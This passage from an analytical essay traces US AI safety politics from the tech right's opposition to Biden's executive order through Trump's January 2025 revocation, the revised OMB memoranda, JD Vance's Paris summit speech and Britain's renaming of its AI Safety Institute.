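A group of technology investors and founders, often called the tech right, opposed the order for a different reason. They thought regulation would leave AI in the hands of a few large companies under government control. The most prominent were Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in start-ups. They endorsed Trump on a podcast in July 2024, the week of the Republican convention.

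According to Hetzner's *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*, Andreessen said there that the order would create "an OPEC of AI", a reference to the group of oil-producing countries that coordinate their output. The two men also read out the platform's passage on AI, which they had discussed with Trump over dinner. In the transcript printed in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, the passage is missing the words "Joe Biden's" and "Leftwing". Someone may have cut them just to tidy the text, but the shorter version suits the two men's argument, which was about competition.

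Andreessen's most serious allegation concerned meetings with Biden officials in May 2024, a date given in TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was 'very scared' after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024). He described them several times that year:

- On the July podcast, he said he had warned officials that regulating the technology itself might mean banning kinds of mathematics. They replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era and could do the same to mathematics. Hetzner reports that Andreessen presented this as a verbatim quotation.
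- In November, he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that officials planned "full government control" of a small number of large companies. They had told him not to bother funding start-ups. "You go endorse Donald Trump," he said, when Rogan asked what one does after such a meeting. The exchange is in the Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring*, an opinion column whose writer found him credible but noted that Rogan had asked few follow-up questions.
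- Another version is quoted in MRC Free Speech America's *Trump AI Czar Sacks Blasts Biden Ties* (2026), a conservative advocacy group's article. Here officials expected "two or three big companies working closely with the government".

In these accounts Andreessen quotes the officials without naming them, and the emphasis shifts between controlling the companies and working with them. He also had a stake in the issue, because his firm would lose money if start-ups could not compete and he sat on the board of Meta, one of the largest AI developers. He gave at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Trump, according to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*.

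The meetings probably did not turn the two men against Biden. TIME reported that in December 2023 Horowitz had attacked attempts to regulate "math, FLOPs and R&D" and had said the firm would oppose candidates who threatened technological progress. (FLOPs are arithmetic operations, the unit used for the order's thresholds.) On the July podcast Andreessen called a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains "the final straw". The account he gave Rogan was simpler than the one he gave when he endorsed Trump.

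Biden officials have defended their policy in general terms. In *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming* (2025), Ezra Klein put Andreessen's criticism to Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI. Klein understood Buchanan to be saying that everything was voluntary and that the government had asked only for safety data. Buchanan said that officials should understand a technology before they act on it, and that they had tried to build institutions that would help whoever came next. Not everything was voluntary, because section 4.2 made the reports compulsory. This defence also concerns what the administration did, so it does not establish what someone said in a meeting.

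Sam Altman denied that the Biden administration had planned to let only two or three companies build AI. "I don't think it's true," he told the journalist Bari Weiss, in an interview described in Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. He said he had been in a room with officials and other companies but had never heard such a plan, and he doubted that the administration was competent enough to carry one out. Altman is hardly neutral, since OpenAI would have been one of those companies. But he had no obvious wish to protect Biden's reputation, and he had little to gain by it with Trump about to take office.

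The public record mostly contradicts the idea that the administration planned to create an AI cartel. Biden's order told agencies to promote competition in AI. In January 2024, officials met with critics of monopoly and, according to the White House (2024), committed the administration to using antitrust law on new technologies. The strongest evidence is from July 2024, two months after Andreessen's meetings, when the Commerce Department recommended against restricting models whose weights anyone can download. These models are the main alternative for start-ups that cannot afford to train their own, so an administration that wanted a cartel would have restricted them first.

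Andreessen's fear still had a basis. In May 2023, Biden and Kamala Harris's staff invited the heads of a few leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, to discuss responsible AI (White House, 2023). Less than two weeks later, Altman asked the Senate to license the most powerful models. Such a licence, which Blumenthal and Hawley also wanted, could protect large companies from competitors that cannot afford the process. Biden's reporting duty was much less likely to do so, because it applied only to companies able to pay for enormous training runs. Andreessen may also have mistaken a forecast for a plan. Most of what he remembers could have come from an official who thought that only two or three companies could afford the most advanced models and that the government would have to watch them closely.

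### Two fears of concentrated power

Both complaints were about who will control AI. The House staff feared that officials would decide what chatbots may tell the public. Andreessen feared that a few companies would own the technology and answer to the government. He also shared the staff's fear, and told The Free Press that censorship through AI was "a million times more dangerous" than censorship on social media. Many people who work on AI safety share these worries, which might allow the two parties to cooperate on them.

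The order's critics agreed more about limiting the government's role than about what to do with large companies. Repealing the order would reduce federal influence over developers, but it would not stop a company from tuning a model as it liked, which Google said it had done with Gemini. Vance wanted to break up Google. Andreessen and Horowitz wanted the government to leave start-ups alone, but had no similar plan to limit the power of a company like Meta.

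Both complaints were also easy to extend from the order to the word "safety" itself. If officials call censorship "safety", or large companies use the word for protection from competitors, then anyone who uses it is suspect, even once the order is revoked. In October 2025 David Sacks, the investor who had become Trump's AI adviser, accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is the use of regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, summed up the charge as a claim that talk of AI safety was merely a commercial tactic. Sacks was no longer arguing about Biden's order, which Trump had revoked nine months earlier.

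The Trump administration later adopted a practice open to the same objections. In the summer of 2026 it drew up a voluntary procedure for companies to submit models to the government before release, and it invited companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to review the finished text (Schwartz and Palazzolo, *White House Host AI Companies Tuesday Review AI Framework*). Uninvited companies did not know what was in it, and it was unclear which "trusted partners" would get early access to advanced models (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Altman had already said that OpenAI made "many changes" during talks with the administration before a release, but he did not specify them (Smillie, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*, 2026).

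## The revocation of January 2025

On 20 January 2025, a few hours after taking office, Trump kept his campaign promise to revoke Biden's AI order. He did so through Executive Order 14148, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", which revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. It included no reason specific to AI, but Trump gave one three days later in Executive Order 14179.

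### One item in a list of 78

Biden's AI order is 59th on the list of revocations printed in the Federal Register (2025), between an order on COVID-19 vaccination rules for federal workers and one imposing sanctions on people who undermined peace in the West Bank.

Trump began by complaining that, under the previous administration, DEI had "corrupted" federal institutions, orders "to open the borders" had endangered Americans, and "climate extremism" had driven up inflation and overburdened businesses with regulation. He then told agencies how to carry out the revocations, starting in section 3(a) with an instruction to end "unlawful and radical DEI ideology".

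Read literally, the revocation order treats a company's report on biological weapons as DEI, though probably no one in the White House saw it that way. The order also revoked Biden's orders on drug prices, clean cars and succession at the Agriculture Department. Trump's staff probably wrote one set of reasons for the whole list without considering how well it fitted each item.

The association with DEI still had some basis. Trump also revoked Biden's February 2023 order on racial equity, and the Biden White House had taken its definition of "algorithmic discrimination" from that order, according to *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025). Anyone who read the list of revoked orders would have seen the AI order among orders on equity, gender and climate. The list is good evidence of political coding but much weaker evidence of what officials thought about testing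 AI models.

Trump used the word "safe" favorably at this point, promising in the same order to make the nation "united, fair, safe, and prosperous again".

### The reasons given three days later

On 23 January Trump signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which fills less than two pages of the Federal Register. He wrote that the country had to develop AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" to keep its lead. He set a goal of "global AI dominance" to promote "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". The word "safe" appears only once in the order, in the title of Biden's order.

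The order contains three instructions:

- Trump's advisers on science, on AI and on national security had 180 days to write an action plan for achieving dominance.
- The same advisers had to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new goal, as far as the law allowed.
- OMB had 60 days to revise two Biden memoranda, one on how agencies use AI and one on how they buy it.

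The phrase about ideological bias had no legal effect on the review of the old policies. It appears in the statement of purpose, but Trump told his advisers to judge those policies against the goal of dominance, which he defined separately and without mentioning bias. A test for dangerous abilities could pass the review if officials decided it helped the United States stay ahead. Trump did not define "ideological bias" or name any policy that had caused it, and left that for the July order on "woke AI".

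The administration soon attributed the revocation to the second order, issued on 23 January. A White House fact sheet from the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), said that "today's" order revoked Biden's. Trump repeated the claim in December 2025 in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), crediting the 23 January order with ending "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry". But the 23 January order itself refers to Biden's as already "revoked", and the notes to the US Code, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, attribute the revocation to item (ggg) of the 20 January list.

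The slip is legally harmless, but it matters for anyone trying to establish motive. The administration now says Trump revoked the order to free an industry. The document he signed to revoke it cited DEI, borders and climate, and left out the economic argument. That argument was not an afterthought, since the platform had given both kinds of reason in July 2024.

### What ended

The duty to report was the most important requirement to end. It was still in force when Trump revoked the order, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety*. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule in September 2024 but never finished it, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*. Without that rule, the duty ended with the order. Trump also ordered a general freeze on new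 regulations the same day, which stopped work on the rule.

It is hard to say how much information the government lost, because the exchanges were confidential. The immediate loss was probably small, because Grok 3, the first model known to exceed the order's general threshold, came out only the following month. The loss grew with each very large model that companies trained after that. Companies could still volunteer their results, but officials could no longer require them to share them. Sixteen companies had made voluntary commitments on safety and security to the Biden administration.

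The freeze also stopped the rule on foreign customers of American cloud companies, which the Commerce Department had proposed in January 2024. The rule stopped because it was unfinished and had come from Biden's order. Nobody in the White House seems to have argued against it specifically, and many China hawks would have liked it. Cameron Kerry of Brookings, quoted in IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*, did not imagine that the new administration would want advanced models to reach "China or other hostile actors".

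Agencies had also paused other AI work by 23 January, according to Eric Gastfriend, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit group that supports AI safeguards (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025, *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies*). The group described such a pause as normal after a change of president, so the pause is poor evidence of hostility to AI safety.

### What survived

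Agencies had finished nearly all the tasks in Biden's order. "The executive order's work is completed, whether or not it's rescinded," said Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group. The agencies' reports and guidance, including NIST's on generative AI, stayed in place unless an agency withdrew them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* therefore described the repeal itself as having "little substantive impact". That is right about the finished work, but it leaves out the reporting duty, which had no completion date.

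The US AI Safety Institute (AISI), which NIST had set up to test advanced models, also survived, because the Commerce Department had created it under existing powers. Many people assumed that it would end with Biden's order because his administration had announced it the day after he signed the order. Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, overstated the revocation's effect by describing it as reversing the creation of infrastructure for testing frontier models. The institute was the main part of that infrastructure, and neither of Trump's orders mentioned it.

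In August 2024 the institute had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. These agreements were voluntary and did not depend on Biden's order, so they continued. Without the reporting duty, however, the government could no longer demand test results from a company that was unwilling to share them.

The institute also had support beyond the Democratic Party. Americans for Responsible Innovation had helped lead a coalition of more than 45 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Palantir, that asked Congress to establish the institute in law. Members of both parties had sponsored bills to do so. Americans for Responsible Innovation still expected the new administration to change at least the institute's name, which the Commerce Department did in June.

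Trump left Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI in force for the time being, but put it under review twice in one week. The memorandum told defence and intelligence agencies to run pilot projects with frontier models and set safeguards for their use. On 20 January, Trump told his National Security Advisor to review all of Biden's national security memoranda for harm to "American values", among other things. The review of 23 January also covered the AI memorandum, because Biden's AI order had required the memorandum.

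Two more of Biden's orders were not on the list. One dealt with cybersecurity and the other with building data centres on federal land, as the law firm Wiley noted in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO*. Biden had signed the data centre order only six days before leaving office. When a reporter asked about it on 21 January, Trump did not seem to know it but said it sounded like "something that I would like". He kept it until July 2025. Trump was evidently willing to keep an AI policy that Biden had signed, at least when it supported more construction.

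### The rules for the government's own AI

The revision of OMB's memoranda is the best evidence of what the administration objected to, because officials had to go through Biden's text and decide what to keep. Shalanda Young, Biden's OMB director, had issued the main memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, in March 2024 (Young, 2024). It cited two laws as well as Biden's order. One of the laws, the AI in Government Act of 2020, requires OMB to issue guidance of this kind, so Trump could have the memo rewritten but could not lawfully leave agencies without such guidance.

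Trump's OMB director, Russell Vought, published the replacement on 3 April 2025, ten days after the deadline. Young had divided risky systems into "rights-impacting" AI, such as software that decides who gets benefits, and "safety-impacting" AI, such as software that controls a power grid. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) merged the two into "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as civil rights, access to public services, health or critical infrastructure. Friedler and Selbst found that the new category covers largely the same systems as the old pair.

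The main changes were in what agencies had to do about such systems:

| | Young's memo, March 2024 | Vought's memo, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use, impact assessment, monitoring | Required | Required |
| Human review and appeal | Required for rights-impacting AI, where practicable | Required, when appropriate |
| Telling people about a decision that harmed them | Required for rights-impacting AI | No requirement |
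| Letting people opt out | Required for rights-impacting AI | Only in pilot projects, when possible |
| Discrimination | Reduce unlawful discrimination, "harmful bias" and losses of equity | Look for breaches of civil-rights law and apply "appropriate mitigations" |
| A system that does not comply | Stop using it | Stop using it |
| Deadline for compliance | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

Both memos let an agency's chief AI officer waive a requirement. Vought's *Memo 25-21* (AGORA, 2025) requires the officer to put the reasons in writing, report them to OMB within 30 days and recertify the waiver each year. The agency must also publish a summary. Vought kept the exemption for national security systems.

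Friedler and Selbst found the continuity between the two memos more notable than the changes, as did Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025), which also covered the memos on buying AI. Sorelle Friedler had contributed to Biden's version, so she had a reason to see its influence in the new one, but was also well placed to notice what was missing. She and Selbst offer several explanations for the continuity: a government with more than 2,000 uses of AI needs common rules to function, rewriting everything would have been a great deal of work, and some of the same people were involved. Lynne Parker, who presented the new memos for the White House, had worked on AI policy in Trump's first term and under Biden.

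A person can still appeal a decision made with AI, but agencies no longer have to disclose that they made the decision that way, so someone whose benefits stop may never learn that there is anything to appeal. Agencies that had missed the first deadline also gained another sixteen months. The Federation of American Scientists describes the new system as more flexible and more dependent on each agency, which can mean less paperwork or less protection.

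Vought also removed some uses from the list of those that agencies must presume to be risky, including protecting the integrity of elections and voting infrastructure, many uses in schools, and copying a person's likeness without consent. An agency might still have to treat an election system as high-impact, because the general definition covers critical infrastructure and civil rights, but it would have to reach that conclusion itself. Vought kept facial recognition, police monitoring of social media and the assessment of immigrants on the list. He also kept any use of AI to block, hide or limit the reach of "protected speech", the danger that Jordan's committee had warned about.

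### Which words went

Friedler and Selbst report that the words "equity" and "bias" do not appear in Vought's memo, and they think the administration meant to narrow the protection. Some of the change could be ordinary editing, since the new memo is about a third shorter than the old one and merging the two categories made many passages redundant. But Young had told agencies to deal with harmful disparities whether or not they were illegal, while Vought mentions only illegal discrimination. Later in April, Trump narrowed that category too by declaring that the legal doctrine of disparate impact "violates our Constitution".

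Vought treated "safe" and "trustworthy" quite differently. He told agencies to prefer AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient", a phrase from Trump's 2020 order, and he cited that order in the first line of his second memo, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). In April 2025, a senior Trump official could still write approvingly of safe AI if he meant a government system that worked properly and if he could cite Trump as the source.

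### Criticism and defence

Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office under Biden and helped shape his approach to AI, called the revocation a "politically motivated repeal with no thoughtful replacement". She described the second order as "backward looking" because it made agencies re-examine programmes "that are already helping people". She said the revised OMB memoranda would show whose rights and safety the administration considered worth protecting.

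Her first criticism was fair on 20 January, when there was no replacement. Gastfriend called the order of 23 January "a placeholder" until the administration had a full strategy. On her later question, the memoranda were less bad than she seems to have expected. Most safeguards for patients, benefit claimants and criminal suspects remained. The people who lost most were those harmed by a system that treats groups unequally without clearly breaking the law.

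The administration's defence was that Biden had imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control" on companies that develop and deploy AI. When it published the memoranda, the White House (2025) added that bureaucracy had slowed the government's own adoption of AI, and promised "strong protections" for privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. The claim about bureaucracy is plausible, and the memoranda largely keep the promise. The claim about companies is weaker, because the reporting duty did not apply to those that only deployed AI. Biden did not "paralyze" the industry either, since xAI trained Grok 3 while the duty applied. Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale and a supporter of the new administration, called Biden's order too long but declined to name anything harmful in it.

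Chilson's objection to the use of the Defense Production Act was a better defence of the revocation, since a president who doubts that he has a power should stop using it. In his two orders, Trump neither makes this argument nor suggests another way for the government to learn what the most capable models can do.

The results of the revocation did not match its stated reasons well. Trump complained about DEI when he revoked Biden's order, yet most of the safeguards against discrimination and error in government AI survived in a weaker form. The compulsory reports on weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication, which had nothing to do with DEI, ended entirely. Bob Gourley, a former chief technology officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, described the practical effect more accurately than the revoking order did. In a post quoted by The Washington Times (2025), he celebrated the end of an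 order that "AI doomers & decels worked so hard to put in place", using "decels" to mean people who want to slow AI down.

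## The Paris summit of February 2025

Trump's January orders barely mentioned AI safety. Vice-President JD Vance addressed it much more directly on 11 February 2025, in his first foreign speech in office, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The summit was the third in a series of international meetings that had begun fifteen months earlier as the AI Safety Summit.

### From Bletchley to Paris

Rishi Sunak, Britain's Conservative prime minister, held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, just after Biden signed his order. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, issued a joint statement, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether through misuse or a failure of human control.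 They also mentioned fairness, privacy and bias, recommended a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, and expected to hold "future international AI Safety Summits".

After Bletchley, governments never held another summit under the name "AI Safety Summit". In Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU placed innovation and inclusivity beside safety as "inter-related goals", which The Korea Times (2024) described as a departure from Bletchley. Safety was still prominent in Seoul, where sixteen organisations promised not to develop highly advanced AI that people could not control, unless they could reduce the risks. But in the last line of the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the leaders looked forward to "the upcoming AI Action Summit to be held in France". The United States, under Biden, agreed to this text. The word "safety"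 was therefore no longer in the summit's title more than five months before Trump won the election.

President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the Paris summit with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. Macron wanted to convey optimism about AI and attract investment, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. More than 1,000 people attended, whereas Sunak had limited Bletchley to 100, and Macron announced over €109 billion of investment in French AI. Researchers still discussed loss of control over AI, mostly at side events.

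### Harris in London

On the day the Bletchley summit opened, Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech at the American embassy in London that widened the meaning of AI safety. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she accepted that AI-designed bioweapons and AI-enabled cyberattacks could threaten humanity's existence. She then described other harms that, to many people, "also feel existential": a faulty algorithm removing an elderly man from his health plan, an abusive partner threatening a woman with faked explicit photographs, and biased facial recognition sending a young father to prison. Her last example was a flood of AI-generated misinformation, and she asked whether that was not "existential for democracy".

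Harris used these examples to argue that the definition of AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats against individuals, communities and institutions. There is a reasonable case for this, since a man imprisoned because of a software error has suffered serious harm from AI, and a government that worries only about future catastrophes does nothing to help him.

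Harris's definition of safety, which included misinformation, was politically damaging, however, because she gave it in the same speech that announced the government's new testing body, the US AI Safety Institute. She had explicitly connected AI safety with misinformation, a connection that House Judiciary staff later had to infer from Biden's order and the companies' voluntary commitments.

### What Vance said

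*Vance offers an 'America First' argument on AI deregulation* (Associated Press, 2025) reported that Vance "referred derisively" to Harris's speech. The full transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (Vance, 2025), does not support this, as Vance named neither Harris nor Biden. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". Sunak's Conservative government had chosen the title he was dismissing, though his audience could hardly have missed the contrast with Biden. A radio report carried by Connecticut Public (2025) noted that he criticised European regulation instead of attacking Biden.

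Vance then announced four main points:

1. American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States would be the partner of choice for other countries and businesses.
2. "Excessive regulation" could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".
3. AI had to remain "free from ideological bias", and nobody would turn American AI into "a tool for authoritarian censorship".
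4. The administration would keep AI on a "pro-worker growth path", so that it created jobs and made people more productive. AI would "never replace human beings", he added.

Vance used the word "safety" five times in about fifteen minutes. He first used it to dismiss the summit's old title. The second use was in his most quoted line: "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He said countries would win it by building power plants and chip factories. The next two uses came in a warning about companies that ask for safety regulations. The last came near the end, when he conceded that his argument did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters". He did not mention biological weapons or loss of control, or say which safety concerns he would keep.

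Vance's most substantial argument against safety rules was that the people demanding the most aggressive regulation were very often those who "already have an incumbent advantage in the market". He said politicians should therefore ask whether a proposed rule would help the public or the company proposing it. Andreessen had made the same complaint, but Vance was more careful because he did not claim to know the answer in every case. Politicians had good reason to ask, since Altman had requested licences in 2023.

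Miles Brundage, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI, accepted part of this argument. In *Emergency blog post* (Brundage), written at the airport on the way home, he agreed that governments should be wary of industry capture, and said he had left the company partly to be taken more seriously on policy. But he argued that large companies were not the only ones warning of serious risks in the near future, and that some company leaders continued to give such warnings under Trump even though they had little to gain from it. He pointed to a new international report on the risks, which he thought was well protected from industry influence. Yoshua Bengio had coordinated the report, which had more than a hundred contributors, and published it a week before the summit.

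Vance's argument that big companies see safety rules as their best protection from competitors also fits poorly with their behaviour in Paris, where most of them did not ask for such rules. Many of the companies that had made safety commitments in Seoul had since published the frameworks they promised, but CSIS found that none presented its framework at the summit. They talked about innovation and new products instead. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was an exception among company leaders and called the summit a "missed opportunity".

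### The language of freedom

Vance treated safety as a distraction but spoke at length about the abuse of power, using the word "authoritarian" four times. He said foreign adversaries had used AI to "rewrite history, surveil users and censor speech", and that buying their subsidised technology meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He did not name China, but he clearly meant it. He also warned against letting AI fall under the control of "massive players looking to use the tech to censor or control users' thoughts".

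Vance continued this argument immediately after the passage on safety regulation, accusing governments, businesses and non-profit organisations of advancing "ahistorical social agendas through AI" and mocking image generators that depicted George Washington as black. From the order of his remarks, a listener could easily conclude that the companies seeking safety rules were also the ones building "woke" models, and for the same purpose. Vance offered no other evidence for that connection.

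Vance and Harris disagreed most sharply about misinformation. Harris had called it a danger to democracy and included it in AI safety. Vance criticised the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, for making American companies remove content and police "so-called misinformation". He said that protecting a child from a predator online was one thing, but preventing an adult from reading an opinion that the government considered misinformation was "something quite different". Both thought they were defending a free society, Harris from people who would use AI to deceive the public and Vance from officials who would decide what counted as deception.

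People who work against AI-enabled authoritarianism could agree with much of what Vance said about surveillance, censorship and powerful companies. But he attributed the threat to foreign regimes, European regulators and parts of the technology industry, and proposed no limit on what an American government might do with AI. His promise to "ensure" that American systems were free from ideological bias even implied more government power over AI, because someone in government would have to decide what counted as bias.

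He closed with a story about holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French general who fought in the American Revolution. He said such weapons were "dangerous in the wrong hands" but tools for liberty and prosperity "in the right hands", and he compared them to AI. People who do anti-authoritarian AI work would want limits on the right hands too. The comparison also fits poorly with loss of control, where the danger is that nobody can control the system.

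Vance did take security threats seriously, promising to protect American AI and chips from theft and to stop adversaries from obtaining "AI capabilities that threaten all of our people". Brundage found this encouraging. He wrote that safety had acquired "a bit of a bad reputation in some circles", but that security might have "more staying power" and should attract support from both parties. He also thought Vance's closing concession acknowledged the risks more clearly than a leaked draft of the summit statement did. He was more sceptical about Vance's position on jobs, which sided with economic populists over the tech right. Brundage, who had helped build a team on the subject, said there was no plan to make AI assist workers instead of replacing them.

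Supporters of the speech welcomed the change of emphasis more than the concession. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised a "full-throated rejection" of European regulation and called Biden's approach "fundamentally fear-based". The institute argued that heavy regulation in Europe and America would leave the field to autocratic governments, and that light regulation therefore defended free speech and democracy. In *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, a column for the conservative Daily Signal, Hodges (2025) also wanted Europe to abandon "a regressive overemphasis on AI safety", although he quoted Vance's concession.

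R Street exaggerated the gloom of the earlier summits when it called their tone and recommendations "pessimistic and foreboding". The first sentence of the Bletchley Declaration described AI's "enormous global opportunities", and the governments at Bletchley endorsed regulation that favours innovation. They did not agree to pause or slow development.

### The unsigned declaration

The summit ended with a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists 58 countries, including China, as well as the EU and the African Union Commission. The signatories promised to reduce digital divides, avoid concentration in the AI market, study AI's effects on jobs and energy use, and make AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy".

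The signatories also commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and wrote that the benefits of AI depended on "Trust and Safety". But they dropped most of what Bletchley's organisers had meant by safety, and did not mention catastrophe, dangerous weapons or the control of advanced models. The only specific risk they promised to keep addressing was the risk to "information integrity".

For this reason some safety advocates wanted governments to reject the text as well. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, urged countries not to sign because it found the declaration vague and unambitious, CSIS reported. By contrast, Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Paris AI Summit* welcomed the shift from existential threats to human rights, inclusivity and the future of work. News reports sometimes hid this disagreement. The headline of Semafor's *US, UK refuse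 to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) called the document a "safety declaration" even though leading safety campaigners opposed it.

Reuters reported that the American government did not immediately explain its refusal to sign the summit declaration, and the Law Gazette wrote that it had declined to do so. According to CSIS, American officials reportedly disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Those objections would fit the administration's campaign against DEI. They would also fit a change in American policy, since the Biden administration had agreed in Seoul to promote "socio-cultural, linguistic, and gender diversity" and environmentally sustainable AI. The refusal is therefore better evidence of hostility to the language of inclusion than of hostility to testing dangerous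 models.

Britain did give reasons for not signing, and they were nearly the opposite. A government spokesperson said the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", according to BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington, saying "This isn't about the US". In LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025), an official said Britain had always wanted to ensure "safety is baked into AI from the outset".

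Some observers doubted this explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to identify anything in the declaration that the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade body, welcomed the refusal partly because it preserved "opportunities to work closely with our US partners". The Oxford institute thought that alignment with the United States and Britain's own earlier preferences had both influenced the decision. But Britain signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity, so it had not adopted the objections attributed to the Americans. The government also kept to its explanation, which the minister Twycross (2025) repeated almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July.

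### Britain renames its institute

Three days after Vance spoke, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, used a speech at the Munich Security Conference to rename the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He also said that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" (Kyle, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*).

The UK government described the change as both a new direction and a continuation of existing work. Its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, announced a "reset" and a "revitalised" institute, but quoted Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security "from the start". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always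 focused on".

Along with its new name, the institute gained a team to study criminal misuse, including fraud and images of child sexual abuse, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It would continue to study chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. The AI Security Institute still describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. The new name is therefore weak evidence that Britain had lost interest in those risks.

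A more revealing sentence in the press release said that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". British readers hardly needed this assurance if the team had always concentrated on security, but American Republicans had spent a year arguing that "AI safety" was a cover for both subjects. There is no direct evidence that Kyle wrote the sentence for them, but it addressed their complaint precisely. Rumours were already circulating in Paris that the American institute would also drop "safety" from its name, which it did in June.

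### An American quarrel or a wider change?

One interpretation is that the Trump administration exported an American party dispute. The United States had accepted diversity language in Seoul but rejected it in Paris after a change of president. Britain's disclaimer about bias and free speech came within days of Vance's attack on both. An analysis in Worldcrunch made a broader version of this case. It acknowledged that the declaration's wording was "out of step with the Trump administration's vocabulary", but saw the deeper disagreement as one about regulation and multilateral diplomacy.

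The other interpretation is that governments with very different politics were already moving from safety to growth. The change of title supports this, because the French had scheduled their "Action Summit" while Biden was in office. Macron, a centrist, and Keir Starmer's Labour government both wanted AI to bring investment. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*, citing TechCrunch, reported that the British government's January AI plan did not contain the words "harm", "safety" or "threat". Ursula von der Leyen, the centre-right president of the European Commission, spoke after Vance and also emphasised action and optimism. According to DW, Macron said in his closing address that he favoured cutting red tape, though he still defended the need for rules.

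The second interpretation better explains the summit's title and agenda, because Trump cannot have caused a decision that the French had made by May 2024. But a preference for growth does not explain why Vance mocked safety or connected it with censorship and left-wing bias. Those connections came from the American campaign of 2024. Macron and von der Leyen also talked about opportunity, but they did not treat people who worried about safety as political opponents. Britain's renaming of its AI Safety Institute probably owed something to both influences, since Labour already wanted growth and also had good reasons to stay friendly with Washington.

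Later events also suggest that Europe's change of vocabulary was less partisan. In November 2026 Macron returned to the word "safety" in the title of the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, although the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak. The United States did not sign. Macron had moved away from the word "safety" without ridiculing it, so he could easily use it again.

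## The renaming of the AI Safety Institute

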